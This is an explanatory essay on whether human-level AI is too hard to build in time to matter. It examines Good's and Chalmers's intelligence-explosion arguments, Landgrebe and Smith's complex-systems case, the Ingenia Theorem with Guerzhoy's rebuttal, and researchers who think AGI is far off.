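# Whether human-level AI is too hard to build on a timescale that matters

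## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in AI ability that would occur if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed better ones in turn. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1960s. The process would need a first system able to drive the design of its own successors, usually called a seed AI. A common reason given for setting the subject aside is that a seed AI is too hard for anyone to build.

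As an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligence explosion needs a seed AI.
2. Building a seed AI means solving a particular problem: how to make a machine that can do the work of AI researchers.
3. No human team can solve that problem on a timescale that matters.
4. People can therefore disregard the intelligence explosion.

A critic made roughly this objection in the comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a blog post about the Singularity Institute, a research group that took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. The critic thought building human-level AI would take the whole world generations, rather than a single team years or decades, but conceded that the comments gave no strong justification for this view.

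The usual reply is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that problems that look hopeless can look easy once somebody has solved them. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), contains an example that supports this point, although its author, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses it to illustrate gaps in ability. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design of a compressor-driven air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. They would also have been a poor judge of how far away air conditioning was.

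Even if the reply succeeds, human-level AI may still be hard to build. If we don't know how hard it is, the work could take three years or three centuries. But we could then no longer be confident in the third premise, and without that confidence the step to "disregard" fails.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent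 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Chalmers fills in a step that Good left implicit. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed that machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

Good starts his argument with the ultraintelligent machine already built, so a person who thinks nobody will ever build one can accept every step. He expected the machine to be built by 2000 and to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

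Chalmers makes the building of human-level AI a premise of his argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. His extension premise is that AI+ will come soon after AI, and his amplification premise is that AI++ will come soon after AI+. It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters".

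Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents the explosion. Difficulty is not a defeater in this sense, since people who find the problem too hard do not have the capacity.

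Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing from brain emulation, meaning a simulation close enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour, and from the fact that evolution produced intelligence. The extension premise rests on what he calls extendible methods, which are methods that people can easily improve. If people create AI by such a method, for example a learning algorithm, then improving the method yields AI+. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. The amplification premise depends on a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers treats this thesis as the most crucial assumption of the amplification step, but it concerns what happens after somebody has built the triggering system.

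The "too hard" objection therefore applies to Chalmers's equivalence premise, but it may not contradict even that. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two hundred years away can accept his whole argument and still say it will come too late to matter to anyone now living. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

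Chalmers returned to the point in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answered 26 commentaries on his article. In one of them, the computer scientist Igor Aleksander had objected that existing AI showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but gave little reason to doubt a forecast of centuries. He added that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it. By that rough standard, the objection would justify ignoring the possibility only if human-level AI were almost certainly too hard to build in that time.

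### Human-level AI

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in a piece for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, but on the assumption that one scale of intelligence fits all systems. That assumption is hard to apply to a machine that is very good at some things and bad at others.

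A more workable definition of human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. A draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper on the intelligence explosion has similar wording, "virtually all domains of interest". Katja Grace and her collaborators, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*, used a stricter definition when they asked researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI's looser definition is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) list it among many others in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

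Suppose a system proves theorems better than any living mathematician, but drafts poor contracts, misreads diagrams and loses track of any project that lasts a month. It is not human-level AI, because the definition covers "virtually all cognitive tasks" rather than an average, so a superhuman score in one field cannot make up for failures in others. The system also fails OpenAI's test, since mathematics is a small part of paid work, and it has no obvious place on Chalmers's single scale. As Goldfeder and colleagues point out, it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player, and nobody considers such a program a general intelligence.

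Goldfeder and colleagues further conclude that people are not general either. They argue that humans are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and cannot see their own blind spots. They therefore consider AGI the wrong target and think the field should aim for systems that learn new and important tasks quickly. That may be sound advice for engineers, but it does not undermine the definition above, which compares machines with people and does not require people to be good at everything.

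Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use, and no standard list of tasks exists. Calling a system general has a definite meaning only relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure of success and a budget of time and computation. Majumdar proves that a very small change in the weighting can disqualify a system that had qualified. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is human-level, so part of any dispute over when human-level AI will arrive will be a dispute over the list of tasks. For an intelligence explosion, though, some tasks matter far more than others.

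### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, later described a seed AI as a system with general problem-solving abilities slightly beyond those of humans, which would start designing better AIs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant. The description combines a general level of ability with a capacity to design AI, but a system could have one without the other.

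Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, name one absolute prerequisite for an explosion: the system must be smart enough to understand its own design and to think analytically and imaginatively about improving it. They say a machine that can do general household work might meet the bare minimum for AGI and still, like many people, be useless in an AI laboratory. With only such machines there would be no explosion, because progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans think. Loosemore and Goertzel date the start of the explosion to when a sufficiently qualified AI starts work at a research laboratory.

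They assume that this system will also be a general intelligence, able to compete with the best human minds. Strictly, their requirement is only competence at AI research, which a system could have while being hopeless at housework, negotiation or writing novels. Chalmers notes that the path to AI++ could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors. He adds that humans are the clearest example of something with that capacity, and that it is not obvious that less intelligent systems could have it. It is an open question how much AI research depends on general good sense, for example in choosing which experiments to run. If it depends on nearly everything people can do, a seed AI will have to be close to human level.

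Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. His example is programming. The mathematical skill of the system described above would qualify only if proving better theorems also led to better theorem-proving machines, and much of the work of building those machines is programming and experiment. A system can improve quickly without being a seed AI. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed the best human players within three days. Yudkowsky saw nothing in it that he would call a seed AI, and its skill at Go gave it no skill at designing Go programs.

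### How developers make present models

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and train it on an enormous body of text. The network assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the one that actually follows more probable. Over trillions of words, the network acquires grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of them help with prediction. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a person or an automatic check grades the attempts, for instance by testing whether a program runs correctly. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Finally, developers run the model as an agent, with software that lets it repeatedly search files, write and run code, read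 the results and choose a next step until the task is finished. The weights usually stay fixed during this use, so the model keeps what it finds out in its working text or its notes.

This way of making models leaves some doubt about what it would mean for one to understand its own design. Engineers know the training procedure in detail, but they cannot tell from the weights how a network does most of what it does. A seed AI would need an understanding that human researchers don't yet have if it had to understand its weights, but only what they already know if it had to understand the procedure. The weaker requirement fits better with Loosemore and Goertzel's picture of an AI at work in a laboratory. Chalmers also gives a reason to prefer it. Aleksander had argued that designing a more-than-human system takes complete self-knowledge, and Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial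 evolution may reach intelligence without it, by a route quite unlike the human one.

### Four meanings of "too hard"

Some people who call the problem too hard mean that it is impossible. If so, the third premise holds for every timescale, and an intelligence explosion will never start by this route. One version is what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff, in which more intelligent systems could exist but humans are not intelligent enough to create them.

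Others think that human-level AI is possible but that essential ideas are missing, so more work along present lines will not produce it. They usually conclude that it is far off. This follows only if the missing ideas are many or will be slow to come, because a single missing idea could be found next year.

People who call human-level AI "too hard" may also mean that it looks too hard now, without knowing how hard it really is. In that case, nobody can yet tell whether it is too hard, and the sensible response is to spread probability over a wide range of dates rather than dismiss the possibility.

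Or people may know roughly how to solve the problem but be unable to pay for it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* quotes a calculation of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord about Grok 4, a model that the company xAI trained on 200,000 specialised chips. Ord estimated that a developer using reinforcement learning alone would need 1,000,000 times the total training computation to get a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next. That would mean replacing every chip with five new data centres, each the size of the original, and then using five years of the world's electricity. The estimate covers one method at one time, and much better models than Grok 4 have since appeared without using anything like those resources. This reading implies that human-level AI is far off if costs rise faster than budgets, but close if costs fall fast enough,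 since it grants that the method is known. It may not contradict Chalmers's equivalence premise, because he allows that a shortage of resources could count either as a missing capacity or as a defeater.

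## The view that human-level AI cannot be built at all

The claim that human-level AI is impossible does not depend on a forecast, and people have argued for it in different ways. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments by the kind of limit they rely on. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He concluded that human thought goes beyond what a standard computer can compute. Other critics accept that a suitable program exists but doubt that anyone could run it, or learn it from data, in a feasible amount of time.

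Two of the arguments are detailed enough to check premise by premise. The first is that nobody can model a mind, and the second is that no machine can learn to behave like one.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a thesis from their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that human-level AI cannot be built at all. The University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. The university also reports their view that nobody could engineer a machine to rival a crow.

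Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct a mathematical model of a complex system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

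Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, not as a synonym for "complicated". They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has an unstable space of possible states. They see the obstacle as the lack of a model, so a faster computer would not help. They call themselves strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

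The argument depends on a mathematical property called ergodicity. It is defined for systems with a set of possible states, a probability for each region of states, and a rule that moves the system from one state to the next while preserving those probabilities. Such a system is ergodic if every region it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1, which means that the states do not divide into separate compartments. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system the average of a quantity along one long history equals its average over all possible states. An observer can therefore learn what to expect in general from a single history, if it is long enough. In a non-ergodic process, the average along one history may never converge, or may converge to a different value.

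Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which is exactly 5% growth per round, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

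Training reduces a machine-learning model's average error on a set of examples, and developers use that average to estimate its error on future cases. The estimate is sound if the future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution a model encounters in use always differs from the one it was trained on. If they are right, even excellent training results are no guarantee of later performance.

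The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because it is non-ergodic, yet two multiplications and a coin toss describe it completely, and any laptop can simulate a million players. They acknowledge that such a simple case does not carry over to real complex systems. But it still shows that non-ergodicity alone does not put a system beyond modelling, so their argument must rest on the other features on their list. They also move too quickly from "no guarantee" to "no success". Doctors who trained on the patients of the 1990s had no guarantee of coping with those of the 2020s, but many did.

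### Simulating a brain

A common reply to such arguments is that the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems. The physicist David Deutsch made this idea precise by proposing that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He had a quantum computer in mind, since a classical one cannot simulate quantum systems exactly. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate it.

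Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, they say that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, they argue that nobody can get the right equations and the exact starting state that a simulation needs. For a brain, this means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had all this. Third, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict what happens in an open environment.

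A neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function.

These are good answers to the claim that physics or the approximation theorem already shows human-level AI can be built, but they do much less to show that it is impossible. The point about 10^26 particles rules out copying a particular brain particle by particle. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation requires only a match in behaviour, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that matching behaviour also takes measurements nobody can make.

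In their answer about a single history, they concede more than they seem to intend. Every person is a single history of a non-ergodic system. If a simulated engineer responded to questions, drawings and test results as the real engineer would, it could do the engineer's job, even though it, like the engineer, could not predict the course of an open world.

### Ability without a model of the brain

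The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a machine needs an adequate model of the human brain to match what people can do. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith state this assumption openly in their book, where they call software emulation of the human neurocognitive system "the only way" to engineer such intelligence. Rapaport, an AI researcher at Smith's university, distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour from emulating it. A machine simulates the behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the behaviour if it also goes through the same internal steps. A pocket calculator, for example, simulates a clerk doing long division without emulating the clerk.

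Human-level AI is a standard of performance, so it requires at most a simulation of the brain, which need not be exact. As Rapaport notes, there is no generic brain to copy, and human ability covers a range, so a machine only has to perform within that range. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a claim that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The second part may well be true, but the first is false, because people reached the moon by rocket.

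Landgrebe and Smith say they reject strategies that avoid emulation, but Rapaport regards it as an open question whether intelligence requires a brain. Rapaport also objects to their premise that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically, because it mixes an epistemic "cannot" (no method known today will work) with a logical one (no method could work). Alan Turing proved a logical impossibility when he showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result as an example of the impossibility they have in mind, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only evidence about existing methods.

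They come closest to closing the gap when they discuss future mathematics. Smith says in the University at Buffalo announcement that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. The book adds that leading figures, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. The appeal to authority also works against them, because the textbook they rely on for their definition of complex systems rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them algorithmic.

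The book also assumes that a machine cannot replace people in complex tasks if its predictions are inexact, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport argues that people, too, have to act on partial models of the world, because a complete model would be too much for anyone to use. The fair test for a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

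Landgrebe and Smith's more technical reason for demanding accuracy is that the results of an approximate model of a complex system deviate exponentially from reality. This is a problem for a weather forecast that must run for weeks without new data. A driver, however, can correct errors before they grow. A small misjudgement of another car's speed would become a large one within a minute, but the driver looks again within a second. People constantly depend on the same kind of correction in conversation and laboratory work.

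Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. By their own account, no adequate mathematical model of the brain's surroundings exists, so adequate responses must be possible without one. They could answer that a computer, unlike a brain, has to run a model of something, and that in this case it would have to be a model of the brain. But this repeats the emulation premise, which they have not shown to be true.

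They also argue that test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores of current models, though they acknowledge that bad tests do not show that human-level AI is impossible. They predict that continually renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Their own figures fit that prediction poorly. When a programming test that used private code to prevent leaks first appeared in 2025, leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks. This was far below their scores on the older public test, partly because the new tasks were longer and harder, but a machine that could not cope with unfamiliar material would have scored close to zero.

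### The argument from intractable learning

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so that a program with human-like behaviour exists. Their claim is that finding it by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and they offer a mathematical proof.

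The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free, unbiased examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. Given a way to sample from D and a limit K on program length, she must find a program A whose behaviour is approximately human-like.

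They set the standard for "approximately" very low. Let n be the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B(s) be those that a person might display in s. A program that picked behaviours at random would succeed with probability |B(s)|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 would be human-like, and that n is 100. Chance is then 1%, and with a margin of 1/n² the program has to be right 1.01% of the time. Her method doesn't even have to find such a program reliably, as long as its probability of success is also more than negligible.

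Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here, Perfect-vs-Chance, starts with examples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program below a given length predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which case holds. Although the cases are very different,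 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing them is intractable.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
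4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in one of its many attempts, and if no program beats chance, it can't find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. Like most results of its kind, it assumes that the problems in a large class known as NP have no fast general solution, which Guerzhoy describes as widely believed but unproven.

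Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also rule out building a mind in parts, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported the result as meaning that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level cognition through machine learning.

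### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The symbol D means the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently. The reduction needs the second meaning because it feeds the learning method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on those examples, and then the contradiction would not arise.

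The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured, and a learning method can exploit structure. A record of chess moves reflects the rules of chess, and a photograph of a street has regularities that random dots lack. Cryptographic hash functions, by contrast, scramble their input so thoroughly that earlier outputs don't help predict the next one. No method can learn to predict them, so no method can work for every distribution. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn from examples, and Guerzhoy argues that the theorem establishes only this.

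To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics of the Ingenia Theorem does not refer to people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with "ImageNet labels" throughout. The proof then implies that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but researchers showed in 2012 that a neural network could learn to do this well.

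A defender of the theorem could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's second example answers this objection with a task that is easy to learn for images of any size: classifying them as darker or brighter than 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

The mistake is to infer that one case is hard because the worst case is hard. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the problem in logic of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. No known method is fast on every formula, but if each clause contains at most two variables, a computer can settle the question quickly, however long the formula is. Showing that a given formula is hard therefore requires an argument about that formula itself. Similarly,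 the Ingenia Theorem implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it does not settle whether they all fail on the distribution of human behaviour.

The published work partly answers this criticism. Van Rooij and colleagues limit the theorem to distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, and Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij treats this limit as significant. But the limit excludes far too few distributions. A computer can efficiently sample gibberish that no person would ever produce, as well as the outputs of hash functions.

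Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions do not make the conclusion follow either. Van Rooij and colleagues intended them to make her task easier than a real engineer's. The perfect data and low standard of success do make it easier, but having to succeed on any distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

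### What a sound proof would have to show

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like or human-level behaviour, because a hard problem cannot be reduced to one that nobody has defined. Finding that definition is a serious obstacle, given Majumdar's result that a tiny change in how tasks are weighted can change whether a system counts as general.

The proof would then have to show that learning is intractable even given the structure of that behaviour. Guerzhoy stresses that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, have a bias that suits natural images. A proof would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour, including those nobody has thought of.

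Guerzhoy doubts one possible shortcut, which is to look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. The argument would be that people can follow algorithms, and some algorithms are impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs, so some of what people do might be too. But people do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the problem becomes artificial. For example, no machine can learn to predict messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key, but other people can't either.

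Even a proof that avoided all these difficulties might not rule out human-level AI. The Ingenia Theorem concerns imitation, where Dr. Ingenia's only information about what counts as success comes from samples of human behaviour. Human-level AI has to perform tasks as well as people do, and many tasks provide other information about success. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and a programming system can learn from whether its programs run correctly. A seed AI could make quite unhuman mistakes as long as it was good at AI research. To support the objection's third premise, an impossibility proof would have to rule out these routes too.

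An argument that human-level AI cannot be built would also have to be consistent with the existence of human beings. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event took place.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible. He has not proved that the structure of human behaviour makes it learnable, and he allows that people may never discover a good inductive bias for learning it. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before any formal proof that such a system is possible.

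## The view that it is possible but far off

Many researchers think that human-level AI is possible but needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet. They doubt that scaling (using more computation, more data and larger models) can make up for its absence. Some conclude that human-level AI is decades away.

One of the best known is Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and co-author of Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, who left Meta to start AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that he considers large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots and agents, a dead end. LeCun made the case again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of his remarks, he said the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. He pointed out that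 any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions. He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised LLMs for years. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (December 2025), he said they lack models of the world but give people a chance to think about what living with AGI would be like. François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the industry had concentrated so heavily on LLMs. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished the remark in October 2026, but *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) dates it to 2024, so it isn't evidence of his view of the latest models.

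At least one prominent researcher, Rich Sutton, seems to have moved towards this camp. He is known for "the bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Marcus, in *The last few months have been devastating*, writes that Sutton endorsed his criticisms of LLMs in September 2025. Sutton can hold both positions, as Goldfeder and colleagues do, because a method can improve with computation and still be the wrong method.

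### Dreyfus and Moravec

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of the argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). AI researchers then wrote programs that followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities. Some proved theorems in logic or played draughts, and many researchers expected more work of the same kind to lead to general intelligence. Dreyfus replied that people think differently, because they see what matters in a situation without checking every possibility and cope with ambiguities that no rule-writer foresaw.

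Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples and later overtook those rules, already existed when he wrote. Frank Rosenblatt had built a simple one in the late 1950s, but researchers lacked the computers, the data and some of the training techniques to make them work well. The field did spend decades on an inadequate method, as people who think human-level AI is far off would expect, but part of the reason was a lack of computing power rather than a missing idea.

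In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this is because the skills most natural to people are the ones most critical to their survival, which are not necessarily the simplest. LeCun's teenage driver is a recent example of the difficulty. If Moravec was right, a machine that proves a great theorem may still be a long way from clearing a table. Even so, he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

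### The missing abilities

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard maintains that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. Other lists overlap with this one, including some from people who run AI companies. According to the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis names continual learning and world models.

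Continual learning means learning on the job. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so after six months of work at a firm it keeps only its notes, and reading a surgeon's notes does not teach someone to operate. A larger network has the same problem. Developers cannot simply let the weights keep changing, because a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew before.

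Data efficiency means learning from few examples. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two students get the same mark in an exam, one after reading a single textbook and the other after reading every past paper. The first will probably do better when the syllabus changes. On Chollet's definition, scaling improves a system's performance by giving it more experience, much as reading more past papers raises a student's mark. Goldfeder and colleagues also put speed of learning first, and they add that nobody could finish testing every skill one by one.

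The worry about reliability has a mathematical version, which Goldfeder and colleagues take from a lecture LeCun gave in 2024. An LLM produces its output one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If every step has a probability e of going wrong, and a wrong step ruins the result, then the probability that n steps all go right is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concludes that producing output step by step in this way is unsuited to long tasks.

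LeCun's formula assumes that errors can't be repaired. If an agent runs its program, sees it fail and fixes 99 of every 100 mistakes, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and it completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Even without repairs, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish with a given probability. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the length of certain software tasks that leading models complete half the time has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. Under the formula, this means the effective error rate on those tasks has halved at the same pace. The formula is a reason to expect difficulty with long tasks, but it doesn't rule out better models completing them.

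Marcus has a different remedy for unreliability. His essay in the *New York Times*, summarised by Simanaitis (2025) in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*, calls for world models, some built-in core knowledge instead of learning everything from scratch, and neurosymbolic systems. These systems combine neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules, such as logic solvers, because a network's reasoning is only plausible, whereas a solver's conclusions are certain if its premises are true. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, draws the same distinction.

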